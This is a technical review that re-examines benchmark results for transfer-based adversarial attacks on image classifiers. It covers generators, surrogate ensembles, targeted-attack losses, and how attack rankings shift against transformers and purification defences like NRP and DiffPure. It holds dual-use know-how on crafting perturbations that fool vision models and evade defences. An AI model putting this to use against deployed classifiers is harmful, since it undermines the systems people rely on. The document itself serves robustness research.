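The generators beat a simple baseline. I-FGSM on ResNet-50 left the nine other victim models with 87.79% accuracy, while GAPF left them with 58.0%, CDA with 73.8% and C-GSP with 83.3%. The generators used a different surrogate, ResNet-152, but GAPF's 30-point lead is probably too large for that to explain. As with the feature attacks, much of the apparent advantage comes from comparing with a weak attack.

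Li and colleagues note that an attacker can't simply add the back-end to a generator, because the generator doesn't iterate. The attacker could still apply random transformations during training. GE-ADVGAN, a newer generator, does something similar by changing the image's frequencies, but it averages only 52.2% in the 2026 benchmark, well behind LTP. It also differs from LTP in other ways, so its result is weak evidence about whether GAPF trained with the back-end's four transformations would close the gap.

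### Why the same generator looks so strong in 2026

Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 75.07% for LTP and 38.3% for momentum. TransferAttackEval also ranks generators highly. Neither result contradicts TA-Bench, because the baseline, budget and victim models all differ.

The answer depends most on the baseline. Momentum is a weak one for this purpose, and neither evaluation includes TA-Bench's back-end. Several training-free attacks in the 2026 benchmark do about as well as LTP. DeCoWA averages 74.4%, L2T 76.4% and OPS 91.2%. These attacks compute many gradients per image, whereas LTP does its extra computation during training.

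The other two evaluations use a budget of 16/255, twice as large, and generators such as CDA use nearly all of it. LTP's success rate averages 87.5% on the seven undefended victims other than ResNet-50. In TA-Bench, the strong back-end on ResNet-50 reached 84.7% at the same budget, but on different victims, so these figures can't rank the two attacks. They do suggest that GAPF's large deficit at 8/255 may not hold at 16/255.

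The victim models used in 2026 also suit the generator better. LTP succeeds on at least 98% of images against all four convolutional networks, which are older designs, and against Visformer, a transformer that includes convolutions. It succeeds on only 53.5% against ViT and 69.7% against PiT, consistent with the weakness Li and colleagues found. Swin is an exception, at 94.1%.

The 2026 table doesn't list the classifier each generator was trained against. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless they state otherwise, but three of the seven generators fool VGG-16 about 20 percentage points more often than ResNet-50, which would be odd if they had been trained against ResNet-50. LTP's average is 73.0% whether ResNet-50 or VGG-16 is left out.

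LTP's score also changed less than CDA's between evaluations. In the 2024 results published with *TransferAttack*, the toolkit behind the same benchmark, LTP averaged 74% on the four transformers, compared with 79% in 2026. CDA rose from 26%, which was below the momentum attack's score at the time, to 61%. The idea behind CDA was the same in both evaluations, so its score depends heavily on which trained generator the evaluators used or how they ran it.

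### What a plain average does

In their original ensemble attack, Liu and colleagues averaged the surrogates' predicted probabilities, and Dong and colleagues later tried averaging the class scores or the losses instead. These sound interchangeable, but equal weights don't always give the models equal influence. Let $p_j$ be the probability that surrogate $j$ assigns to the correct class. With averaged probabilities and equal weights, the gradient is

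$$\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_j p_j\Big)=\sum_j \frac{p_j}{\sum_i p_i}\,\nabla\big(-\log p_j\big)$$

Averaging the surrogates' probabilities gives more weight to those the attack has not yet fooled, without a separate weighting scheme. Suppose one surrogate still assigns 90% probability to the correct class and another assigns 1%. The first surrogate's loss gradient gets a weight of 0.90/0.91, or 99%, whereas averaging the losses would give each surrogate a weight of 50%.

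Four methods try to improve on a plain average:

- **SVRE** (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) tries to stop disagreement between the surrogates from leading the attack into a poor local optimum.
- **AdaEA** adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack and reduces conflicts between their gradients.
- **CWA** (common weakness attack) looks for an image where the losses are flat and the surrogates' local optima lie close together.
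- **SMER** perturbs the image on one surrogate at a time and sets the ensemble weights by reinforcement learning.

SVRE borrows the variance-reduction trick that network training uses. It computes the average gradient $\bar g(x_k)$ over all surrogates, then takes several inner steps from $x_k$, each with one randomly chosen surrogate $j$. At the inner image $z$, it uses

$$\nabla L_j(z)-\nabla L_j(x_k)+\bar g(x_k)$$

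If surrogate $j$'s gradient for some pixel was 0.8 at $x_k$, where the average was 0.3, and is 0.7 at $z$, the attack uses 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.2. The surrogate's own bias largely cancels, leaving the average plus the change in the surrogate's gradient since $x_k$. Every inner step requires at least one more gradient, so SVRE also needs more computation than a plain average. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) reported that SVRE significantly outperformed existing ensemble attacks.

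### Reweighting gains almost nothing

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. The right-hand column excludes these and averages over the other nine models (four transformers and five defences). The last row is a momentum attack that uses ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

| Attack | Published average, 13 models | Average on the nine other models |
|---|---|---|
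| MBA (MoreBayesian) | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| Plain average | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9% | 30.1% |
| Momentum, one surrogate | 38.3% | 27.7% |

Wang and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform plain ensembles. Three of the four score below the plain average, and CWA is nine points below it on the nine other models. AdaEA leads by 0.4 points on those models, mostly because of a single defence, and is marginally behind on the four transformers.

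The conclusion fits the toolkit's 2024 results somewhat better. With a different set of surrogates, SVRE beat the plain average on seven of the eight transformers and defences tested, by an average of 2.5 points, while AdaEA and CWA led by less than one point. So reweighting may help a little with some groups of surrogates, but it isn't a dependable improvement, because whether it helps or hurts depends on the group.

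A plain ensemble of four surrogates beats momentum on ResNet-50 alone by almost 25 points on the nine other models, but computes four times as many gradients. DEM, which resizes and pads several copies of the image, does better using only ResNet-50. It averages 56.9% on the same nine models, nearly five points more than the ensemble. DEM and ensembling change different parts of the attack, so an attacker could combine them.

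### One surrogate or four?

The table's caption states that all its attacks used the four surrogates simultaneously. For three of them this is doubtful.

Ghost Networks, which attacks random variants of a network, almost certainly used ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. It succeeds 99.3% of the time on ResNet-50, but only 77.4% on VGG-16, 70.6% on MobileNet-v2 and 51.6% on Inception-v3. An attack with full access to all four should fool each of them nearly every time, as the plain average does. The 2024 documentation also lists Ghost Networks among the attacks that modify a single surrogate.

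Wang and colleagues attribute Ghost's low score to limited diversity among the ghost models, but the comparison is between one base network and four. Compared with momentum on ResNet-50, Ghost gains 2.4 points on the nine other models. The gain would be larger without Ghost's 9.9% on Swin, which looks like an error because momentum alone reaches 28.1%. The original paper, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2020), argued that the number of networks matters for transfer but that training them independently matters less. A fair test would compare four ghost variants with four independently trained networks.

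LGV and MBA, which draw many models from one fine-tuned network, probably used ResNet-50 alone as well. Li and colleagues ran both that way in TA-Bench, following the official code. LGV's 80.6% on Inception-v3 is far too low for LGV to have had full access to that model. MBA's untargeted scores, all above 96% on the four networks, would fit either set-up. In the 2026 targeted test, however, MBA reaches 97.1% on ResNet-50 but 39.4% on Inception-v3, where the plain ensemble reaches 98.9%.

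If so, MBA's lead is more impressive than it looks in the table. Its many versions of one network beat four different networks by 11 points on models that neither attack could access. But LGV's variants trail the plain ensemble by eight points, so it matters how the attacker produces them. MBA also requires fine-tuning, which the plain ensemble doesn't if the attacker can download four suitable models.

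Newer papers also claim large gains from a single surrogate. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) builds its ensemble from versions of one network saved during training. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (2025) uses one surrogate and reports a success rate 19.1 points above the best earlier method, ensembles included. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) instead combines several vision transformers, altering each one and reweighting them automatically. The 2026 ensemble table includes none of the three, so these claims still rest on the original papers' comparisons.

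### Does it help to ask the victim?

Another group of ensemble attacks uses the victim's answers to choose the weights. The attacker first crafts a perturbation $\delta$ for a given set of weights $w$:

$$\delta(w)=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_j w_j\,L\big(f_j(x+\delta),y\big)$$

The attacker then sends $x+\delta(w)$ to the victim, adjusts $w$ according to the reply, and crafts the image again. The victim's operator can now notice the queries, but the attacker searches only a handful of weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES, 2022) reported successful targeted attacks with 20 surrogates and an average of three queries, at least 30 times fewer than existing methods needed.

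In *TransferBench* (NeurIPS 2025), Brau, Pintor and colleagues argue that such results came from overly favourable tests. Earlier papers had attacked weak victims and had not examined how much the choice of surrogates contributed or whether the queries were needed. The number of surrogates also varied widely among the eight published attacks compared in *TransferBench*. SubSpace, Hybrid and DSA originally used three; SimbaODS, GFCS and GAA used four; DSWEA used ten; and BASES used 20. An attack with 20 surrogates might win because one of them happens to resemble the victim.

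TransferBench covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, grouped into three kinds of scenario. In the homogeneous scenario, the surrogates come from the same architecture family as the victim, while in the heterogeneous scenario they come from different families. In the third, the surrogates and victim are similar, but the victim is robust. Brau and colleagues give every attack the same query budget within these scenarios and record its success rate and average number of queries per success.

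They also add baselines that don't use queries to refine the attack, including a "naive average" with fixed equal weights. This baseline may still query the victim to check whether an image worked, but it doesn't change the weights in response. An attack with several queries gets several attempts, so it has to beat repeated tries rather than a single one. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time with no learning between them. Real attempts on one photograph are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller.

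Brau and colleagues found that the published attacks all did worse than the baselines in every scenario. They also found that checking for success without updating the weights worked better than refining the weights. In their paper, they report little to no benefit from refinement, but on their poster they make the stronger claim that it never improved on the naive average.

The choice of surrogates mattered much more. Attack success was high when the surrogates came from the victim's own family and fell sharply when they didn't, so Brau and colleagues attribute most of the previously reported gains to similarity between the models rather than to the attack algorithms. Refinement did not help most with a mismatched group, even though it might have been expected to find the few useful members. One possible reason is that no weighting can make up for a group in which every surrogate is unlike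 the victim.

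## Did the gains reported for targeted attacks survive?

In *On Success and Simplicity* (2020, final version 2021), Zhao, Liu and Larson re-evaluated targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong label, and found that earlier work had used too few iterations. With more iterations, a very simple loss beat a more elaborate one. Some newer methods do far better than that loss in the 2026 benchmark, but L2T, an input transformation for untargeted attacks, has the best score.

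### Why one chosen label is harder

An untargeted attack can work just by damaging the evidence for the correct class, because any of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels counts as a success. A targeted attack must also add evidence for one specific wrong class, and the victim model has to recognise that evidence. When Zhao, Liu and Larson removed the limit on the perturbation's size, it began to resemble the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer depends on features that different models, and people, associate with that class.

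Adding this evidence takes many iterations. In *SoK*, the transfer success rate of a targeted momentum attack with DI (random resizing and padding) rose from less than 20% to nearly 80% as the attack ran longer. Success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of this gain.

More iterations help only if something keeps the attack from overfitting. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or TI alone made little difference. Momentum also had poor targeted results in TransferAttackEval.

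### What happened when the attacks ran longer

Zhao, Liu and Larson used 1,000 images, each with a preset target label, and a budget of 16/255. Every attack included momentum, TI and DI, and only the loss differed. They compared three:

- **Cross-entropy**, which most earlier targeted attacks used.
- **Po+Trip**, from *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, which measures the distance to the target on a scale that steepens as the attack gets closer. A second term pushes the image away from its original class.
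- **The logit loss**, which is just the target's class score (its "logit") with a minus sign.

The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Loss | DenseNet-121, 20 iterations | DenseNet-121, 100 iterations | DenseNet-121, 300 iterations | VGG-16, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% | 30.4% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 34.4% |
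| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% | 62.7% |

Earlier papers typically stopped at 20 iterations or fewer, when the losses differ by less than three points on DenseNet-121. After 300 iterations, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points. The surrogate still matters a great deal. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, no loss succeeded on more than 13.2% of images.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

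Let $z_j$ be the surrogate's logit for class $j$ and $p_t$ the probability it gives the target. The cross-entropy loss for the target is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_t$ is $e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_t$ itself. The two losses therefore have these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = -(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

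Here is how they compare when the target has a single rival class:

| Target's lead over its rival (logits) | Target probability | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.12 | −1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.0067 | −1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.000045 | −1 |

Once the surrogate assigns the target class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes, even though the victim model may not yet predict that class. The logit loss avoids this problem because its gradient with respect to the target logit is constant.

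This doesn't fully explain the difference in transfer. With one rival $r$, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = -(1-p_t)\,(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_r)$$

In theory, fading alone shouldn't weaken the attack. The fading factor multiplies the whole gradient, but the usual momentum formula divides each gradient by its own size before adding it, and a sign step ignores size. Fading could still matter through rounding errors, or in code that skips the division, where the large early gradients would dominate the running total.

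The formula also shows that cross-entropy, unlike the logit loss, works partly by lowering the rival's logit. Zhao, Liu and Larson tested another loss that does this, the C&W loss, which compares the target's logit with that of its strongest rival. It did worse than the logit loss, even without the cutoff that normally stops it at a chosen margin. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit.

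*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found that the logit loss also raises other classes' logits considerably, and proposed ways to keep the target's lead over them growing. One is to divide all logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy. Dividing by 5 reduces the lead of 10 in the table to 2 and the target's probability from 99.995% to 88%, so the gradient fades later.

### Harder tests changed the ranking

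Many earlier papers tested targeted attacks with an ensemble of surrogates and a victim of similar design. In this easy setting, Po+Trip had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 iterations (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%), so its apparent advantage came from stopping early. The logit loss reached 88.1%, barely ahead of cross-entropy, because all three losses had little room left to improve. When the victim's architecture differed from all the surrogates', the logit loss clearly led, and Po+Trip was sometimes the worst of the three.

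The choice of target label also affects which loss does best, so a test with only easy targets would have favoured the wrong one. When the target was the model's second choice for the original photograph, cross-entropy did best, with 89.9% against 83.8% for the logit loss. When it was the least likely of the 1,000 classes, the logit loss did best, with 52.8% against 38.2% for Po+Trip and 25.1% for cross-entropy.

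Zhao, Liu and Larson also attacked Google Cloud Vision with 100 images, crafted on four different surrogates. They counted an attack as successful if the target, or a class with a similar meaning, appeared in the service's list of up to ten labels. The logit loss succeeded on 18 images, Po+Trip on eight and cross-entropy on seven. In the untargeted test, the logit loss and cross-entropy each succeeded on 51.

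### Simple attacks against trained generators

At the time, the strongest targeted attacks needed extra data and a separate model for each target class. TTP trains one generator per target, so an attacker who wanted to cover all of ImageNet would have to train 1,000 of them. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared TTP with the logit loss on ten targets. These are the success rates against DenseNet-121:

| Budget | Surrogates | TTP | Logit |
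|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16/255 | Four ResNets | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8/255 | Four ResNets | 63.2% | 92.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, the logit loss outperforms even resource-intensive methods such as TTP. That holds for the surrogate ensembles, but with one surrogate and the usual perturbation budget, TTP was ahead by four points here and by six on VGG-16. TTP probably lost more at the smaller budget because it draws patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations.

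The evidence against FDA, which trains small classifiers for each target class and layer, is weaker. Its code wasn't available, so Zhao, Liu and Larson copied a test from the FDA paper that starts from random noise and sets no limit on the perturbation. Even cross-entropy beat FDA in that test, but the result doesn't show how FDA performs on photographs with a normal perturbation limit.

### An untargeted method leads in 2026

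Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 iterations in their February 2026 benchmark, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most methods. The published averages include the surrogate, so the third column shows the average over the other seven undefended models.

| Attack | Designed for | Seven undefended victims | Published average, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Untargeted | 77.6% | 56.6% |
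| M3D (generator) | Targeted | 61.9% | 46.8% |
| Everywhere | Targeted | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| CFM | Targeted | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| TTP (generator) | Targeted | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| BSR | Untargeted | 27.0% | 23.6% |
| DeCoWA | Untargeted | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| OPS | Untargeted | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| ODI | Targeted | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Logit | Targeted | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Logit Margin | Targeted | 14.4% | 14.5% |
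| FFT | Targeted | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Po+Trip | Targeted | 6.4% | 11.6% |
| SU | Targeted | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| BFA | Untargeted | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| ILPD | Untargeted | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Wang and colleagues' results contradict their claim that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform untargeted ones. L2T, an untargeted method that learns which transformations to use during the attack, matches or beats Everywhere on all 13 models, although they call Everywhere the state of the art. Two other untargeted methods, BSR and DeCoWA, also beat ODI and SU, which were designed for targeted attacks. As in the untargeted tests, some of L2T's lead may come from extra computation.

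The claim does hold for loss functions. BFA and ILPD did well in untargeted attacks, but they almost never make other models predict the chosen label, and even on the surrogate they succeed only 24.8% and 14.2% of the time, respectively. Their losses damage the features that support the correct class without pushing the image toward a particular alternative. A transformation doesn't change the loss, so the attacker only has to substitute the target label and reverse the direction of the step.

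OPS had the highest untargeted average, but its targeted results look wrong. It reportedly produces the chosen label on 45.2% of images against an adversarially trained model but on only 19.7% against VGG-16, which has no defence. The adversarially trained model misclassifies about 40% of images under even the weakest untargeted attacks, so the evaluators may have counted any wrong label as a success for OPS on the defended models. That would also explain why its published targeted average is so much higher than its average on undefended models.

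### Which purpose-built methods gained?

CFM (clean feature mixup) and Everywhere both improve on the logit loss by more than 30 points on the undefended victims. CFM resembles Admix, but it randomly mixes features of ordinary photographs into the adversarial image's features within the surrogate's layers. The evidence for the target therefore has to remain effective when features of other images are present. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks many small regions of the image together, so that evidence for the target should be present in whichever regions a victim relies on.

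Po+Trip and FFT both score below the logit loss, as Po+Trip did in 2021. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that both methods improve on logit-based losses, and that methods working on intermediate features consistently beat those working on logits. Po+Trip itself works on logits, and only CFM supports the claim about intermediate features.

FFT fine-tunes the features of a finished adversarial image, so its result depends heavily on the attack that made the image. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it fails to help. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), FFT raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack from 30.5% to 49.3% when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. The gains were generally larger for weaker starting attacks.

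SU trains the perturbation to work on random crops as well as on the whole image. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reported an average gain of 6% over ODI, which renders the image onto random 3D objects, but in the 2026 re-evaluation, SU trails ODI by more than 16 points on the undefended victim models. The original tests combined SU with the logit loss and other standard components, so it may need those to work well.

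I would also be careful with the tie between the logit loss and Logit Margin. Each fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only about 57% of images, but in Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests the logit loss fooled its surrogate essentially every time. Something in the 2026 set-up seems to limit both methods, which could hide a difference between them.

### Generators and ensembles

M3D is the best targeted generator in the 2026 tables, 17 points above TTP in the published averages. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers, called discriminators, and penalizes disagreement between them as well as failure to produce the target label. An image that both classifiers give the target label is less likely to depend on the quirks of either. M3D beats every purpose-built iterative method in the table above but trails L2T, which doesn't need a trained generator, by almost 16 points on undefended victims.

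The ensemble results are harder to interpret because the low scores probably reflect a poor set-up more than the limits of ensembles. The plain average of four surrogates has a published score of 26.2%, but nearly all of that comes from the surrogates themselves. On the nine models outside the ensemble, it succeeds on just 0.3% of images. Yet Zhao, Liu and Larson reached 99.4% against DenseNet-121 with an equally weighted ensemble, using the logit loss, DI and surrogates closer to the victim. SVRE fails on ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, in more than 90% of cases. The best ensemble method, SASD-WS, averages 42.2%, followed by the untargeted method MBA at 40.5%.

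### The old iteration limit is still in use

Some recent work still runs targeted attacks for too few iterations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., July 2026) ran several untargeted methods in targeted mode, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. OPS averaged 11.7% on three other undefended models, and no other method exceeded 1.6%. The paper uses these low rates to argue that common untargeted tests overestimate genuine transfer. But its settings list only ten iterations, half the number at which the 2021 re-evaluation found little difference between the losses. The results therefore don't show how much targeted transfer these methods can achieve with more iterations.

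But longer runs don't help much against adversarially trained models. In the February benchmark, every targeted attack except OPS, whose figures are doubtful, succeeds on 0% to 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained victim. L2T, Everywhere, CFM and M3D all score 0.2%, so the large differences between them on undefended models disappear.

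## Do the rankings hold when the victim models or defences change?

The rankings mostly hold on undefended classifiers. Attacks crafted on a convolutional network usually succeed less often on transformers than on other convolutional networks, but they rank in nearly the same order on both. Defences change the order more. NRP and DiffPure, for example, both clean up the image before it is classified, yet the kinds of attack that rank high against one can rank low against the other.

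A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ attacks whose positions differ by $d_i$ places:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ depends only on the order of the attacks, so success rates can fall to a tenth without changing it. A swap between two neighbouring attacks also counts the same whether their success rates are nearly equal or far apart.

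### Twelve attacks on four kinds of network

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) re-ran 12 attacks against 18 ImageNet models. These included convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks and dynamic networks. Units in a spiking network fire only when their accumulated input passes a threshold. The dynamic networks first process a shrunken copy of the image, then process parts of the image in more detail only if the first prediction has low confidence.

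Nine of the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table averages their success rates for each kind of victim, leaving out ResNet-50. The rates count only images that had fooled the surrogate.

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Seven transformers | Four spiking networks | Three dynamic networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |
| SGM | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |
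| DI | 68.4% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 23.5% |
| IR | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
| NI | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.7% | 20.2% |
| Momentum | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| VT | 48.3% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 19.6% |
| PGD | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| TI | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |

LinBP's success rate falls from 80% on the convolutional networks to 11% on the transformers, but the ranking of the nine attacks hardly changes. Eight move by one place and VT does not move, so Spearman's $\rho$ = 1 − 48/720 = 0.93.

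One of those swaps, between LinBP and SGM, is large. LinBP leads by nine points on the convolutional networks and trails by five on the transformers. The February 2026 results of Wang and colleagues show the same reversal, with LinBP scoring 72.1% to SGM's 64.9% on three convolutional victims, but 30.7% to SGM's 33.9% on four transformers. In TransferAttackEval, however, LinBP also beats SGM on the one transformer tested.

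The correlation between results on convolutional and spiking networks is 0.68, because momentum and NI overtake SGM, DI and IR on spiking networks. Momentum also does unusually well on spiking networks when the surrogate is the transformer ViT-B. With that surrogate, it beats DI by 69.6% to 58.0% on spiking networks but loses by 24.5% to 36.5% on convolutional networks.

For dynamic networks the correlation is only 0.25, mostly because TI moves from last place to first. Without TI, it is 0.79. TI's success also depends on Yu and colleagues setting the required confidence to zero, which should make the network always accept its answer from the shrunken image. Most attacks did worst with this setting, but TI didn't, probably because TI blurs the gradient, and shrinking an image removes fine detail but leaves smooth patterns largely intact.

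VT's ranking is harder to trust. It trails momentum on all four kinds of victim but is well ahead in the 2026 benchmark, so its settings here may have been poor.

Yu and colleagues also propose three stricter scores: the success rate against a combined classifier that averages the outputs of all 18 models, the average number of models an image fools, and the share of images that fool all 18. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM has the highest success rate against the combined classifier (21.6%, against 13.4% for LinBP) and the largest share of images that fool all 18 models (1.2%, against 0.5%). But LinBP fools the most models on average (8.3, against 7.7 for SGM). The best attack can therefore change with the scoring rule even when the victims stay the same.

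They conclude that earlier work overestimated transfer and that no single adversarial image transfers to all popular models. Their results contradict the second claim, since 5.6% of the images made with DI on ViT-B fooled all 18 models. The third score is also stricter than most attacks require, because an attacker usually needs to fool only one model.

### Convolutional networks and transformers in later tests

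The newer results cover more methods. The table below compares the methods' order on convolutional victims with their order on other victims. It excludes the surrogate, and tied methods share a rank. The last column mixes all attack families and counts RFA twice, once for each of its surrogates.

| Compared with convolutional victims | 27 gradient-update attacks, 2026 | 19 input transformations, 2026 | 25 attacks of all kinds, TransferAttackEval |
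|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| NRP | 0.97 | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| DiffPure | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

One entry again accounts for much of the lower correlation for transformers in TransferAttackEval. RFA with a strongly robust surrogate ranks 19th on the convolutional victims and second on ViT, and without it the correlation rises to 0.94. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates have a stable advantage over ordinary ones across both architectures. That fits the strongly robust surrogate less well than RFA's slightly robust one, which ranks third on the convolutional victims and fifth on ViT.

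High correlations can still hide changes that matter for particular methods:

| Methods compared, 2026 | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| DEM / SIA | 91.1% / 90.0% | 65.3% / 74.2% |
| P2FA / BFA | 93.2% / 90.4% | 69.5% / 73.5% |
| BPA / AWT | 92.1% / 89.5% | 58.0% / 74.5% |

DEM, a variant of DI that uses many copies of the image, slightly beats the block-based transformation SIA on convolutional victims but trails it by nine points on transformers. Tests on convolutional networks alone would therefore have shown no improvement from SIA over DEM. They would also have ranked P2FA above BFA among the feature attacks and BPA above AWT among the surrogate modifications.

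The ranking of ensemble attacks also changes with the victim models. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), CWA beats SVRE on nine transformers (30.5% against 18.9%) but loses to it on eight convolutional networks (21.3% against 32.4%). CWA's advantage on transformers doesn't seem to be general, since it trails SVRE on them in the 2026 benchmark, which used different surrogates (39.7% against 54.2%).

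### Why NRP and DiffPure favour different attacks

NRP (neural representation purifier) is a network trained to remove perturbations from attacked images. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. In both cases, an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image.

Zhao and colleagues argue that such defences overfit to the kind of perturbation used to build them. These are some of their success rates, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate for the first three attacks:

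| Attack | Three undefended convolutional networks | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI (look-ahead optimizer) | 81.9% | 93.3% | 20.4% |
| DI | 89.3% | 81.4% | 16.1% |
| RFA, strongly robust surrogate | 75.8% | 21.0% | 69.4% |
| CDA (generator) | 98.7% | 3.9% | 62.0% |
| BIA (generator) | 94.4% | 2.6% | 20.0% |

Across all 25 entries, the rankings against NRP and DiffPure have a correlation of −0.43, so attacks that do well against one defence tend to do badly against the other. CDA's success rate against NRP is below 9.8%, the share of unaltered images that NRP's classifier gets wrong.

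Zhao and colleagues explain this by the spatial scale of the perturbations. They say NRP learned from smooth, "semantic" perturbations, so it removes the smooth patterns that generators produce but leaves many finer ones. DiffPure uses Gaussian noise, which varies from pixel to pixel, so it is better at removing fine patterns. For example, a perturbation that alternates between +16 and −16 looks much like noise and averages out over neighbouring pixels, whereas a patch raised by 16 throughout looks more like part of the picture.

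This explanation fits the results for NRP better than those for DiffPure. BIA is also a generator, but it succeeds on only 20.0% of images against DiffPure, about the same as PI.

The 2026 benchmark supports the explanation with different attacks. Its version of TI blurs the gradient, which makes the perturbation smoother. Its patch-wise attack (PI-FGSM in its tables) passes any change beyond a pixel's budget to the surrounding pixels. The benchmark includes randomized smoothing because it also adds noise to the image.

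| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformers | Randomized smoothing | DiffPure | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 64.8% | 40.5% | 28.8% | 19.9% | 58.3% |
| TI, blurred gradient | 47.9% | 18.5% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 56.6% |
| VT | 65.0% | 46.7% | 30.5% | 22.9% | 61.3% |
| Patch-wise attack | 64.0% | 19.8% | 35.0% | 38.3% | 60.1% |

TI trails DI by 17 points on the convolutional networks and 22 on the transformers, but leads it by 12 on DiffPure. The patch-wise attack roughly ties with VT on the convolutional networks, trails it by 27 points on the transformers and leads it by 15 on DiffPure. TI and the patch-wise attack also lead under randomized smoothing, but by less. In TransferAttackEval, where TI shifts the image instead of blurring the gradient, TI and DI tie on DiffPure at 16.1%, so TI's lead on DiffPure seems to come from the blurring.

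The NRP results are less consistent. CDA succeeds on 3.9% of images in TransferAttackEval but on 70.8% in the 2026 benchmark. The momentum attack trails the plain iterative attack by 30 points in TransferAttackEval but leads it by 16 in the 2026 benchmark.

The classifier behind NRP may explain part of the disagreement. In TransferAttackEval, PGD succeeded on 100% of images after a defence that reduces the number of colour levels, but it fooled DenseNet-121 only 79.6% of the time. This suggests that the defended classifier was ResNet-50, the surrogate itself. If Zhao and colleagues also put ResNet-50 behind NRP, their scores mainly measure how much of each perturbation survives the cleaning rather than how well it transfers. That could explain the momentum result but probably not CDA's, because CDA fools nearly all the undefended convolutional networks in both evaluations.

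Testing attacks on adversarially trained victims often doesn't produce a useful ranking. Against one such model in TransferAttackEval, every entry except RFA with the strongly robust surrogate scores between 21.7% and 26.0%, close to the model's error rate without any attack.

### Fifteen new victims in TA-Bench

Li and colleagues kept 15 extra victims out of the tuning, seven of them convolutional networks and eight transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the order barely changed on these victims. For the strong back-end alone and with each of eight methods added to it (TAP, FIA, NAA, SGM, RFA, DRA, LGV and MoreBayesian), the correlation between results on the old and new victims is 0.97. LGV swapped places with SGM, and FIA with NAA, but each pair had been less than 0.2 points apart on the original victims.

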